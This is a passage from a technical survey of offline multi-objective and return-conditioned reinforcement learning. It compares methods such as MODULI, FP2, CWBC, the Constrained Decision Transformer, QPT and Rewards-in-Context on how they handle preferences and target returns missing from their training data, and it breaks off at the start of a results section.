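Hypervolume is the usual score for a policy that accepts many requests. It measures the volume of return space that the policy's outcomes dominate, relative to a fixed reference point. If two requests produce returns of (3, 1) and (1, 3) and the reference point is (0, 0), these returns together dominate an area of 5. A third request that produces (2, 2) raises the area to 6.

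Narrow preferences in the training data can reduce hypervolume a lot. On HalfCheetah's amateur data, Zhu, Dang and Grover found that MORvS(P) reached a hypervolume of 5.77 million when trained on the broadest sample of preferences and 4.80 million when trained on the narrowest. The model trained on the narrowest sample still beat the recorded runs, which scored 4.21 million, so it had extended the front somewhat.

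However, hypervolume does not depend on which request produced which outcome. If the robot swapped the first two outcomes in the example, responding to the request for speed with the slow run and the request to save energy with the fast one, the area would still be 5.

Yuan and colleagues therefore add a measure called return deviation, which looks only at requests in the deleted regions:

$$\mathrm{RD} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{k \in O} \left\| G_k - R(\omega_k) \right\|^2$$

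Here *O* is the set of those requests, ω_k is one of them, *G_k* is the return the robot achieved, and *R* is a network that predicts the best achievable return for a given preference. A lower value means the robot came closer to the predicted return.

This measure would be of little use unless *R* was trained on data from the deleted regions. According to the appendix of *MODULI*, Yuan and colleagues trained *R* on the best runs in the full expert dataset, before any deletions, so its training data included the preferences withheld from the policies. *R* would have to extrapolate only beyond the range of the full dataset.

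The predictor is still an estimate, and Yang, Sun and colleagues count only 223 runs on the Pareto front of the expert Hopper data and 102 for Ant. The measure also penalises a policy as much for beating the prediction as for falling short of it. Because it requires the deleted data, researchers can use it to evaluate an experiment, but a deployed system can't use it to detect requests that its own data never covered.

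The published deviations are probably plain distances, not the squared distances the formula specifies. Behaviour cloning on Shattered Walker2d has a reported deviation of 1,720, which would mean a typical miss of about 41 points if it were squared. That would be small, because the hypervolumes for Walker2d imply returns above 2,000 on at least one objective, yet Yuan and colleagues describe these runs as having collapsed. Reading the figures as plain distances doesn't change the ranking much, but it makes the failures much more serious.

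### How MODULI reaches a missing preference

MODULI is a diffusion planner. It starts with random noise and removes it over ten steps until a sequence of future robot states remains. At each step, a network predicts the noise to remove, given the requested weights and a target return. A second network predicts which action leads from the current state to the next one in the plan. The robot takes that action, and MODULI plans again.

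The target return needs care because no run achieved the highest recorded return on every objective at once. Yuan and colleagues therefore rescale each run's return against its neighbours, meaning runs whose weights differ by no more than 0.001 when there are two objectives. If the neighbours' returns for speed range from 1,000 to 2,000, a run with a return of 1,800 gets a score of 0.8. At test time, MODULI uses a target score of 1 on every objective, roughly "as good as the best recorded runs for this preference." On the full expert Walker2d data, this gave a hypervolume of 5.20 million, compared with 2.70 million when they rescaled against the whole dataset. However, a deleted preference has no neighbours, so the data don't determine what a score of 1 means there.

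Yuan and colleagues found that the planner, when asked for a missing preference, tends to produce the behaviour for the nearest covered one. To move it further, they train a second network called a sliding adapter. They freeze the planner and compare its noise predictions at slightly higher and slightly lower weights:

$$\text{adapter}(x,\omega) \approx \frac{\epsilon(x,\omega+\Delta)-\epsilon(x,\omega-\Delta)}{2\Delta}$$

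In this formula, *x* is the partly noisy plan, ε is the planner's noise prediction and Δ is at most 0.001. The result is the rate at which the plan should change as the weight on speed rises. In Swimmer, for example, the robot's movements gradually get larger as this weight rises.

If the data stop at a speed weight of 0.65 and a user asks for 0.74, MODULI finds the nearest covered weight, 0.65, and computes its distance from the request, 0.09. During the ten denoising steps, it moves the weight gradually from 0.65 towards 0.74, and at each step it adds a tenth of that distance times the adapter's output. This extends the trend in the data beyond the range they cover.

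MODULI contains a simple detector for unsupported requests: the distance to the nearest covered weight, which is zero for a covered request and positive for a missing one. But it uses this distance only to set the strength of its guidance. It has no uncertainty estimate that grows with the distance and no threshold beyond which it rejects a request.

How well the trend extends depends on the network as well as the data. Yuan and colleagues tried two activation functions, Mish and ReLU, which are simple curves that a network applies to its internal values. Both networks could learn from the same data, but at missing preferences the planner was more stable with Mish and tended to diverge quickly with ReLU.

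### Results in Walker2d and Hopper

The table lists hypervolume in millions (higher is better), then return deviation in thousands (lower is better). All results use expert data. The full datasets have no deleted region, so they have no return deviation.

| Training data | Behaviour cloning | MORvS(P) | MODULI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, full | 3.74 | 5.14 | 5.20 |
| Walker2d, Shattered | 3.47 / 1.72 | 5.14 / 0.65 | 5.20 / 0.15 |
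| Walker2d, Narrow | 1.88 / 1.88 | 4.85 / 1.45 | 5.10 / 0.28 |
| Hopper, full | 12.3 | 20.2 | 20.9 |
| Hopper, Shattered | 14.9 / 3.92 | 20.6 / 1.10 | 20.7 / 0.22 |
| Hopper, Narrow | 12.9 / 3.83 | 19.8 / 1.37 | 20.4 / 2.42 |

Hypervolume barely changes when preferences are deleted from the training data. MORvS(P) scores 5.14 million on Walker2d with or without the deletion, and its Hopper score rises slightly after it. Return deviation differs clearly even between models with almost equal hypervolume. On Shattered Hopper, MORvS(P) and MODULI are within 1% of each other on hypervolume, but MORvS(P) has five times the return deviation.

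Behaviour cloning does badly at missing preferences. Yuan and colleagues' plots for Shattered Walker2d and the amateur version of Narrow Hopper show extremely low returns that don't match the requests. It was already poor on the full data, and its Hopper hypervolume is no lower after the deletion, so the deletion doesn't fully explain these results. Behaviour cloning did well in Swimmer, though, where its deviation on the Shattered expert data was 7, compared with 6 for MODULI and 16 for MORvS(P). One likely reason for the difference is that Hopper and Walker2d, unlike Swimmer, can fall over, which ends the run, so a few wrong actions ruin the return.

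The planner without its adapter fails less severely. It returns the nearest covered behaviour, probably because it learned to generate whole sequences that resemble recorded ones. Yuan and colleagues treat this as a fault and a sign that the model has memorised its data. But it might be the better response for a system that must not do anything untested, provided that someone tells the user about the substitution.

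MODULI had higher hypervolume and lower deviation with the adapter than without it on most of the nine Narrow datasets where Yuan and colleagues compared the two. They say that MODULI partly fills the gaps and slightly extends the ends.

Narrow Hopper is an exception to the good results. MODULI has a higher hypervolume there than MORvS(P), but its deviation is 2.42 against 1.37. The spread across three training runs was only about 0.05 for each method, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. MODULI reached a wider set of outcomes but was further from the predicted outcome for each missing request. Steering the planner with classifier guidance instead lowered the deviation to 1.11, but it also lowered the hypervolume to 19.5 million.

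The problem isn't specific to Hopper's physics either. On the amateur version of Narrow Hopper, MODULI's deviation fell to 1.33 while MORvS(P)'s rose to 2.88. The random changes to the actions may have spread the recorded behaviour into the missing region, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

Across six tasks and two grades of data, MODULI had a lower deviation than MORvS(P) on all 12 Shattered datasets and on eight of the 12 Narrow ones. Filling a gap between preferences in the data was therefore more dependable than extending beyond their range.

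### Generalising with more stages of training

Yang, Sun and colleagues tried to improve performance on missing preferences by changing the training sequence. Their Foundation Pareto Flow Policy (FP2) uses rectified flow, a close relative of diffusion. Pre-training uses all the runs left after the deletion. The second stage, mid-training, uses only the best of these, those on the Pareto front and the next front behind it. An optional third stage fine-tunes the model on a small sample from the deleted preferences, so results that include this stage no longer test performance on missing data.

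After mid-training, FP2 had a higher hypervolume than MODULI on 11 of the 12 expert datasets with holes. That count uses the FP2 team's rerun of MODULI, and it would be 10 with the scores Yuan and colleagues published. The team also kept the versions of the model that scored best on hypervolume or preference alignment. Measuring those scores requires running the model in the simulator, so a developer with only a fixed dataset couldn't choose versions this way.

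The team also scored the model on the deleted regions alone. In Shattered Walker2d, FP2 reached a hypervolume of 4.87 million without any examples from those regions, and 5.05 million after 1,000 training steps on some of those examples. In Hopper, the same extra training reduced hypervolume from 19.5 million to 18.9 million.

Yang, Sun and colleagues use a preference alignment score to check whether outcomes match requests. It compares the direction from the requested weights to the achieved outcome with the direction from those weights to a reference outcome on the Pareto front. A score of 1 means the directions agree, and 0.5 means they are at right angles. FP2 scored 0.99 in Shattered Walker2d. In Shattered Hopper, mid-training raised FP2's hypervolume from 20.1 to 20.8 million but cut its alignment from 0.92 to 0.56. That stage had only 432 Hopper runs, but the small number of runs can't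 fully explain the drop, because Ant had 264 and its alignment rose.

The alignment scores also conflict with the return deviation results. MODULI's return deviation was excellent on Shattered Hopper and poor on Narrow Hopper, but its alignment score was lower on Shattered (0.43) than on Narrow (0.92). Both results could be right, because the two teams trained separate copies of the model and alignment doesn't measure the size of a miss. But it is still unclear whether MODULI follows requested preferences missing from its Hopper training data, even though the simulator records every return exactly.

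FP2 also accepts requests in words, such as "strongly prioritize speed over energy efficiency." Fixed templates generate these phrases from the numerical weights, and similar weights get the same wording. Removing the text made little difference in most tasks, but removing the numerical weights lowered hypervolume in every task, for example from 20.8 to 19.2 million in Hopper.

Another approach is to train without preference weights. Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, argue that policies trained on particular preferences can overfit to them. They train one diffusion planner for each objective, then add up the planners' noise predictions, multiplied by the requested weights. The weighted sum is based on the KL-penalised solution given earlier, in which the best policy for a mixture of objectives is a weighted product of the best policies for each. No weight vector can be missing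 from training, since none is used there, but the combined plan may still call for behaviour that no run contains. The sum is also only approximate, because the weighted product is exact for finished plans and the planners' predictions are for partly noisy ones.

### When training destroys coverage

A model can also lose preferences that its data originally contained. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) studies robots that collect their own experience during training rather than learning from a fixed dataset. But the loss comes from how training uses the stored experience, and a similar step could affect offline training.

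Hindsight relabelling replaces the preference a robot was given with the trade-off it achieved. Suppose a hopper is given a preference for balancing speed against energy, but it shuffles forward briefly and falls. Relabelling records the trade-off from that attempt as the preference the hopper was given. After many such falls, the critic, a network that estimates how good an action is for a given preference, has learned about only a small range of preferences.

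Bonin and colleagues tested four algorithms on nine tasks. Relabelling worsened results in 19 of the 36 combinations, by up to four standard deviations, improved them in one, and made no clear difference in the other 16. The team had first fixed a separate fault in the usual method, which gave no weight to objectives whose scores are always negative, such as penalties for energy use.

They measured the damage in two ways. Effective coverage counts how many distinct outcomes the policy offers, adjusted for how many preferences each one serves best. Two outcomes that each serve half the preferences count as 2, but if one serves 99% of them, the figure drops to about 1.06. Abandoned preference mass is the share of preferences for which the policy achieves less than 90% of the value it would have achieved without relabelling. In the harmed combinations, abandoned preference mass averaged 69%.

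Abandoned mass tracked the overall harm much more closely than effective coverage did, with correlations of −0.73 and +0.40. This is partly because abandoned mass and the overall score come from the same outcomes. But effective coverage counts how many trade-offs a model offers, not how good they are, so it did not reveal a bad case in Hopper, where the policy's outcomes stayed varied but all got worse.

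In the two-objective Hopper task, one of the algorithms lost nothing when Bonin and colleagues relabelled half of the stored steps. It lost about half a standard deviation when they relabelled three quarters, and 3.5 standard deviations when they relabelled all of them. Keeping a minority of the original requests was enough to preserve most of the coverage.

The repair blends 75% of the requested weights with 25% of the achieved ones instead of replacing one set with the other. This restored 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and cut the abandoned mass from 69% to 6%, but made one previously unaffected combination worse.

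The critic's error did not signal the collapse. In 34 of the 36 combinations, its error was smaller on relabelled preferences than on the original ones, and the harm tended to be greatest where the critic fitted the relabelled preferences best. In HalfCheetah and Swimmer, rejecting relabelled steps with large errors recovered 62% of the loss, while blending recovered at least 87%.

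## Policies asked for results that no recorded trajectory achieved

Users sometimes request a specific result, such as "earn 80 points and break the speed limit no more than ten times," instead of a balance between objectives. MODULI also took a target return, but it scaled the target to the runs recorded near each preference. The methods in this section take the target in raw points, so a user can easily ask for more than any recorded run earned. Developers often do this on purpose because they want the policy to outperform the recorded runs.

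### Imitating the actions that led to a return

Return-conditioned imitation is behaviour cloning with one more input. The software labels every step of every recorded run with its return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the run. A network then learns to predict the recorded action from the robot's state and this label. At test time the user sets the first label, say 4,000. If the first action earns 3 points, the next label is 3,997.

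Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a network learns from unlimited data:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here μ(*a* | *s*) is how often the recorded policy took action *a* in state *s*, and *g* is the requested return. Suppose half the runs turned left in some state and half turned right, and 20% of the left turns and 5% of the right turns led to a return of 100. Then 12.5% of all the runs returned 100, and a request for 100 makes the trained policy turn left with probability 0.5 × 0.20 / 0.125, or 80%. If no run reached 150, the same calculation for 150 gives 0/0. The network still outputs an action, but the data don't determine which one.

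A request can also start within the range of the data and leave it during the run. If the user asks for 100 and the robot earns only 20 in the first half, the remaining target is 80, which may be more than any recorded run earned from that point. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore bound the error from limited data by requiring the remaining target to occur with some minimum frequency in every state, including those in the middle of a run.

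### Training for requests above the maximum

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tests what happens when the target return exceeds the best recorded return. It compares two versions of return-conditioned imitation. RvS, the single-objective forerunner of MORvS(P), receives the current state and the target average reward per remaining step. Decision Transformer receives a sequence of recent states, actions and returns-to-go.

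On a dataset of mostly poor runs, RvS's return followed the target up to about the dataset's maximum and then dropped sharply. Decision Transformer's return stayed level. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that its attention layers were ignoring targets they couldn't use. To check, they merged the state and the target into one input so that the network couldn't attend to one without the other. Performance then fell quickly beyond the maximum, so Decision Transformer was probably reliable because it ignored impossible targets.

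Their method, ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC), makes two changes to training. The first makes good runs more common in the training batches. The software sorts the runs into 20 bins by return and picks a bin with probability proportional to

$$\frac{f_b}{f_b + \lambda}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\bar r_b - \hat r^*|}{\kappa}\right)$$

where *f_b* is the share of runs in the bin, *r̄_b* their average return and *r̂** the best return in the dataset. They set λ to 0.01 and κ to the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. Take a bin with 30% of the runs and an average return 3κ below the best. Its weight is 0.048. A bin with 0.5% of the runs and an average close to the best has a weight of 0.333, so the software picks it seven times as often, although it holds a sixtieth as many runs. Poor runs stay in the training data because they still contain useful information about how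 to move. When Nguyen and colleagues trained RvS on only the best 10% of runs, its score on one Walker2d dataset fell from 54.0 to 47.1.

The second change trains the network to act as the best runs did when someone asks for more than the dataset's maximum. For runs in the top 5%, the software raises the target by a random amount to at least that maximum, then penalises the squared distance between the network's action and the recorded one. If the best run earned 4,000, a run that earned 3,800 might appear with any target from 4,000 to about 7,460. Applying the penalty to the bottom half of the runs as well gave poor results on weak data, because the network then learned to respond to high targets with mediocre actions.

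The table shows scores on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot runs with one objective, where an expert scores 100. The target was always the expert's return. The "medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert, and the "replay" data come from that policy's training, so they include many bad runs.

| Dataset | RvS | Weighting only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium | 73.3 | 54.5 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
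| Walker2d, replay | 54.0 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 72.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 4.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| Hopper, replay | 87.7 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 87.7 |

Across nine datasets, the two changes together raised the average score of RvS from 64.6 to 76.5. Weighting alone sometimes made results worse, because performance still dropped when the target exceeded the maximum. With the penalty added, performance stayed roughly level as the target rose, in one test up to twice the expert's return. The gains were largest where RvS had collapsed. On the medium HalfCheetah data, CWBC only raised RvS to 42.5, the same score as an unmodified Decision Transformer.

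Capping the target at the dataset's maximum would be simpler, but it would not always give RvS its best target, which was 80% of the maximum on the medium Walker2d data and the maximum itself on the other two Walker2d datasets. Finding the best target takes test runs, as choosing between versions of FP2 did. A cap would also rule out any improvement on the data, which CWBC sometimes achieves. When Nguyen and colleagues asked for five times the best recorded return in the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, CWBC fell well short of expert play but still earned much more than the best recorded run, while plain RvS scored around zero.

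CWBC does not warn the user when a requested return is too high. A user who requests expert-level return on HalfCheetah gets a policy that scores 42. A warning would be easy to add, since it only requires comparing the requested return with the highest return in the dataset.

### A reward target with a cost limit

When a request has two parts, comparing each part with the data separately isn't enough. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) give the policy a target reward and a limit on cost, which counts violations such as steps on which the robot exceeds a speed limit or leaves a safe area. Many recorded trajectories may reach the target reward, and many may stay within the cost limit, without any of them doing both.

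They describe the data by a reward frontier. For a cost κ, the frontier RF(κ) is the highest reward of any recorded run whose cost was exactly κ. A request for reward ρ at cost κ counts as infeasible if ρ > RF(κ). Suppose the dataset holds four runs:

| Run | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 |
| B | 5 | 70 |
| C | 10 | 60 |
| D | 20 | 90 |

A user asks for a reward of 80 with a cost of at most 10. The frontier at a cost of 10 is a reward of 60, so the request is infeasible. A model trained on these runs alone might copy D, which reaches the requested reward but exceeds the cost limit, or B, which stays within the limit but earns less. The data doesn't indicate whether the reward or the cost limit matters more.

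The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) uses changes to the training data to determine how the policy responds to infeasible requests. Its software draws many such requests at random and pairs each one with the highest-reward run that stays within its cost limit. For the request "80 reward, 10 cost", that run is B. The software adds a copy of B to the training data, with the same actions but with 10 added to every reward-to-go and 5 to every cost-to-go, so that the copy's starting labels match the request. From these copies, the model learns to stay within the cost limit even when it falls short of the requested reward.

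The frontier is a slightly awkward test for a deployed system because it only considers runs whose cost exactly equals the limit. A request for 65 reward at a cost of at most 10 also lies above RF(10), although B earns more than that at half the cost. This mistake does no harm in training, because the software still picks B. A limit of 7 has no frontier value, because no run had a cost of exactly 7. A better test for warning users would be the highest reward at any cost up to the limit, which Liu and colleagues call the Pareto frontier. In the example, this is 70 for limits of both 7 and 10.

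The CDT experiments used five tasks with simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. A normalised cost of 1 means the robot committed all ten violations it was allowed, and a reward of 100 equals the best in the dataset.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 | 5 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost target | 86.4 | 4.42 | 5 of 5 |
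| Imitation of safe runs only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 0 of 5 |

Relabelling lowered the reward by two points and halved the cost. Liu and colleagues also held the cost limit fixed and raised the target reward. Without relabelling, the reward levelled off but the cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit, whereas with relabelling the cost stayed within the limit even for very large targets. The cost also depended on how CDT chose its actions. CDT draws them from a probability distribution, and when the team made it output a single action instead, the average cost rose to 4.55.

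### Choosing among actions by estimated value

CDT did worse on a wider set of tasks. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran it on 38 tasks, and it exceeded the cost limit on 15 of them. Their method, QPT, keeps the relabelling and adds two networks called Q-functions, one to estimate the future reward after an action and the other to estimate the future cost.

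During training, QPT uses these estimates to push the policy towards actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost, while the imitation loss keeps it near the recorded actions. During a run, the software makes 50 copies of the request with the same cost limit and slightly different reward targets, and the policy proposes an action for each. The software discards actions whose estimated future cost exceeds the remaining allowance. From the rest, it takes the one with the highest estimated reward. The requested reward is therefore only a starting point for a search. If every action failed the cost check, that would be a good time to warn the user that the request had become unsupported.

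QPT stayed within the limit on all 38 tasks. On the nine driving tasks it also earned an average reward of 0.71, compared with 0.42 for CDT. But on three of the tasks where robots press buttons, it stayed within the limit by achieving almost nothing, with rewards of −0.01, −0.15 and −0.33 on a scale where 0 is the worst return in the records. Plain imitation of safe runs also stayed within the limit on those three and earned more. Hu and colleagues say they reported the configuration with the highest reward among those that met the limit. Choosing it requires test runs in the simulator, so the results on the 38 tasks may overstate how well the method works.

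Relabelling still matters in QPT. On a task where a hopper must respect a speed limit, the complete system scored 0.88, compared with 0.66 without relabelling. The number of candidates seems to matter less. On one driving task, the reward was 0.49 with one candidate, 0.50 with 50 and 0.48 with 100, differences no larger than the spread between training runs. Hu and colleagues warn that more candidates increase the chance of picking an action whose estimate is too high, a problem that best-of-N sampling also has with reward models.

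### Achievable requests above the frontier

CDT and QPT both treat a request above the frontier as infeasible, but the frontier reflects only what recorded runs achieved. Suppose two runs pass through the same midpoint. The first earns 50 points before it and 10 after, and the second earns 10 before it and 50 after, so each totals 60. A robot that copied the first half of the first run and the second half of the second would earn 100, and every step it needed is in the data. The rule would still treat a request for 100 as infeasible and pair it with a run worth 60.

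Researchers call this recombination stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned imitation can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data, because it labels each step with the total return of the run it came from. Methods that estimate the value of each step can stitch, which is one reason QPT uses Q-functions, although the relabelled runs in its training data still pull it towards the best recorded results.

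The best recorded return can be far below the best possible return. In a problem that Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct, each point earned on the better of two paths requires a choice that the recorded policy made one time in ten. Only a return of more than half the number of steps identifies the better path. With 20 steps, fewer than one run in ten billion earns that much, so the highest return in any dataset of realistic size would be misleadingly low. Yet a modest number of runs would cover every individual step.

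Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of which datasets are difficult assumes that the data are good and that a policy can hardly beat the best safe run in them. The Atari results for CWBC show that this assumption can fail.

### Returns that came from luck

The frontier test can also make the opposite mistake and pass a request that was achieved only by luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always earns 0.9. The other earns 1 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages 0.1. The recorded policy chose each action half the time, so 5% of the runs earned 1. If a user asks for 1, the test passes the request because the data contain that return. But every run that earned 1 took the second action, so the learned policy always takes that action when asked for 1, and averages 0.1.

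Asking for 0.9 would fix this example, but in another example no request works. Of 1,000 runs, 100 take an action that succeeds 90% of the time and 900 take an action that succeeds 10% of the time, so each group has 90 successes. A policy that imitates the successful runs therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds half the time, although always taking the better action would succeed 90% of the time.

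Their main theorem shows how luck and thin coverage combine. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and *H* is the number of steps. With unlimited data, the average return falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where ε is the largest chance that a step has something other than its usual outcome, and α is the share of recorded runs that earned the requested return. Take ten steps and an ε of 0.001. If half the runs earned the requested return, the shortfall is at most 0.4 points. If one run in a hundred did, the bound is 10.2, which is more than the robot could earn in total and so guarantees nothing. The bound therefore grades a request by how often the data contain it, where the frontier only gives a yes or a no. If nothing is left to chance, ε is zero and a rare return is as trustworthy as a common one.

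A policy that followed an accurate Q-function would avoid the gamble, because the Q-function averages over good and bad luck and would value the two actions at 0.9 and 0.1. This should help QPT, but the theory behind QPT doesn't prove that it does. Hu and colleagues' guarantee also requires a nearly deterministic environment, and it assumes that the Q-functions make the policy more likely to choose the best action.

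We can learn little about luck from the robot benchmarks because their physics is largely predictable. Liu and colleagues assume that a policy can reliably reproduce any recorded run, but they also tested what happens when this is false. They made up to 2% of the high-cost runs in a drone dataset appear to have low costs, then tried two repairs. One pairs each infeasible request with a run drawn from around the frontier instead of always using the best one. With 2% of those runs altered, this kept the normalised cost at 0.86, compared with 0.58 on clean data. The other deletes runs from sparsely populated combinations of reward and cost, and at 2% its cost was 1.32, which is over the limit. They reported no result without a repair, so it's unclear how much either one helped.

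Deleting sparse runs also removed some genuine ones. A single run with high reward and low cost might be a fluke or the only good attempt in the dataset, and its total reward and cost would be the same in either case. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of each transition in a run and discarding the least probable runs. This could identify flukes if the data contain enough similar transitions to estimate those probabilities.

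## Language models given target scores in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains a language model much as return-conditioned robots are trained, using past examples labelled with the results they achieved. The prompt contains a target score for each objective, which the software calculates from the user's weights. A request is easy to compare with the labels in the training data because both are lists of scores.

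### Labelling responses with their own scores

Training starts from a set of prompts and responses, such as the roughly 160,000 in HH-RLHF. Reward models score every response on each objective. The software standardises the scores, rounds them to one decimal place and writes them after the prompt, so a cautious but unhelpful answer might have the labels "harmless 1.3, helpful −0.9". A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model then learns to predict each response from its labelled prompt, which means minimising

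$$-\sum_t \log \pi\big(y_t \mid x,\, r_1(x,y), \ldots, r_N(x,y),\, y_{<t}\big)$$

where *y_t* is the response's *t*-th token and *y_{<t}* the tokens before it. The loss doesn't favour good responses over bad ones. Bad responses stay in the data with their low scores, so the model learns what distinguishes them from good ones.

In a test with a single reward, asking for a higher score produced responses that scored higher. With two or more objectives, the software also needs a rule for turning weights into targets.

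### From weights to targets

Let *R_i* be the target for objective *i*, and let φ*_i*(*R_i*) be the score the model obtains when the prompt contains that target, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest score in the data and 1 the highest. Yang and colleagues choose the targets by solving

$$\max_{R}\; \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(R_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big(\sum_i \big(\lambda_i\,\phi_i(R_i)\big)^p\Big)^{1/p} \le 1$$

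A second constraint requires objectives with larger weights to have rescaled scores at least as high as those with smaller weights. The λ*_i* are scaling factors of at least 1, and *p*, which is greater than 1, expresses how strongly the objectives conflict. With two objectives, λ = 1 and *p* = 2, the scores must lie inside a quarter circle, which allows (0.71, 0.71) but not (1, 1). A larger *p* pushes the boundary outwards. At *p* = ∞ it becomes a square, so both scores can reach their maximum together.

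The solution for *p* = 2 divides each weight by √(Σ*w_j*²). At *p* = ∞ with λ = 1, every target is the maximum, regardless of the weights. To make the targets depend on the weights, Yang and colleagues raise λ*_i* to 1/(*N w_i*) for any objective with less than an equal share of the weight. Its rescaled target is then *N w_i*, where *N* is the number of objectives. They call this rule an approximation and use it in their main experiments.

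The table compares these rules with a linear one that uses each weight as the rescaled target. It assumes that standardised scores run from −4 to 4, which is about the range Yang and colleagues get by replacing the recorded extremes with those of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution. They do this so that a few unusual scores don't determine the targets.

| Request | Linear rule | *p* = 2 | *p* = ∞ |
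|---|---|---|---|
| 100% harmless | (4.0, −4.0) | (4.0, −4.0) | (4.0, −4.0) |
| 80% harmless, 20% helpful | (2.4, −2.4) | (3.8, −2.1) | (4.0, −0.8) |
| 50% each | (0.0, 0.0) | (1.7, 1.7) | (4.0, 4.0) |

Every rule keeps each target within the range for its own objective, because the rescaled targets lie between 0 and 1, although the substituted extremes can put a target slightly outside the recorded scores. None of the rules includes a check that any response achieved the requested combination of scores. Only *p* and λ account for the conflict between objectives, and the developer chooses them without fitting them to the joint scores. Another assumption in the problem is that the model's harmlessness score depends only on the harmlessness target, not on the helpfulness target. In practice, Yang and colleagues also treat φ*_i* as linear, which amounts to assuming that the model achieves whatever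 score the prompt specifies.

If the two scores were independent and normally distributed, roughly five of 160,000 responses would exceed 4 on harmlessness and roughly five would on helpfulness. The chance that even one response exceeded 4 on both would be about one in 6,000, while a few hundred responses would reach the *p* = 2 target for equal weights. That chance and that count are both lower if more helpful responses tend to be less harmless.

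Yet *p* = 2 and *p* = ∞ produced very similar fronts in the experiments, and both did better than the linear rule. The model may respond to a target of (4.0, 4.0) much as it does to any request for high scores on both objectives. The fronts include only average scores, so we can't tell from them how closely individual responses matched their targets.

The first row of the table has a different problem. A weight of zero on helpfulness should mean that the user doesn't care how helpful the answer is, but all three rules turn it into a request for the lowest helpfulness score. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user wants to get a bank job with a fake identity. At 100% harmless, the model replies that it isn't sure it understands and asks what a fake identity is. This is a poor refusal but a reasonable response to the targets in the prompt.

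### What the online stage adds

Yang and colleagues had little data near the front, so they added an online stage. They drew 20,000 prompts from the training set and gave each a target near the front, with the maximum score on every objective except one and a random score on that one. The model wrote a response to each prompt, and the reward models scored it. The team discarded responses that fell below a threshold on every objective, such as the 70th percentile, then labeled the rest with their actual scores and fine-tuned the model on them, together with some of the original data.

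If the prompt requests (4.0, 4.0) and the response scores (1.2, 0.9), the label used in training is (1.2, 0.9). The online stage thus adds examples around the combinations that the model can reach, and a target that had no nearby examples may gain some. But it can't add an example labelled (4.0, 4.0) unless a response scores that high. It also doesn't train the model to handle targets that are out of reach, whereas the Constrained Decision Transformer's training did so by pairing infeasible requests with safe runs.

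Offline training alone produced a good front, and the online stage improved it. Most of the improvement came from the new responses, and the filter added a little more. Training with two online rounds took 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for reinforcement learning on five separate weightings.

None of this adds human judgements. A coverage check should include the generated responses if we want to know what the model has learned, but leave them out if we want to know what the original dataset supports.

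### Selecting responses along a preference direction

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, also found that the joint scores in HH-RLHF cluster in the middle, with few low or high combinations. They argue that a model trained on the whole dataset mostly learns the common combinations and has trouble producing the rare ones, including the high scores that users want. To address this, they train on a small set of responses near the Pareto front.

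The front may contain too few responses, so the software collects them, removes them from the dataset, finds the front of what remains, and repeats. For 11 sets of weights, it stops once it has collected at least 550 responses, or about 0.3% of the dataset.

It then selects from these responses with a preference direction, which is a line in the space of scores. (This direction is calculated from the user's weights, whereas some other methods take a direction as the request itself.) The line starts at the ideal point *r*^max, which has the highest recorded score on every objective, and passes through a compromise point *W*:

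$$W = r^{\min} + w \odot (r^{\max} - r^{\min})$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each weight multiplies its own objective's range. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a request for 80% harmlessness gives a line from (1, 1) through (0.8, 0.2), with harmlessness listed first. Moving along this line from (1, 1) lowers helpfulness by four points for every point it lowers harmlessness.

This line passes almost exactly through a response that no choice of weights could select. In the earlier example about mixing cleaning products, the refusal with one general warning scored 0.84 on harmlessness and 0.35 on helpfulness, and the line passes through (0.84, 0.36). The short guarded answer is about 0.10 away from the line and the plain refusal 0.17, so the refusal with a warning is the best match. Selecting by direction can therefore find responses in dents in the front. Gu and colleagues confirmed this on a subset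 of HH-RLHF that they constructed to have a dent, where selection by direction found training data in the dent but selection by weighted sum found none.

For each set of weights, the software fine-tunes a separate Llama 2 model on the 100 selected responses closest to the line. Because a model may overfit on so little data, there is a second stage. Three of the models, trained for full harmlessness, full helpfulness and an equal balance of the two, each answer 10,000 more prompts. Every model then trains on the 50 responses closest to its line, chosen from the best answers of whichever of these three models has the most similar weights.

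The software selects existing responses, so the training data never include a label, such as (4.0, 4.0), that no response achieved. But it selects the 100 responses closest to the line, however far away they are. If part of the front has no responses, the model for that direction trains on responses that suit a different balance, and the software doesn't warn the user.

### Better fronts and fewer broken responses

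Gu and colleagues compared the methods on harmlessness and helpfulness. They counted a response as collapsed if it repeated a short phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words.

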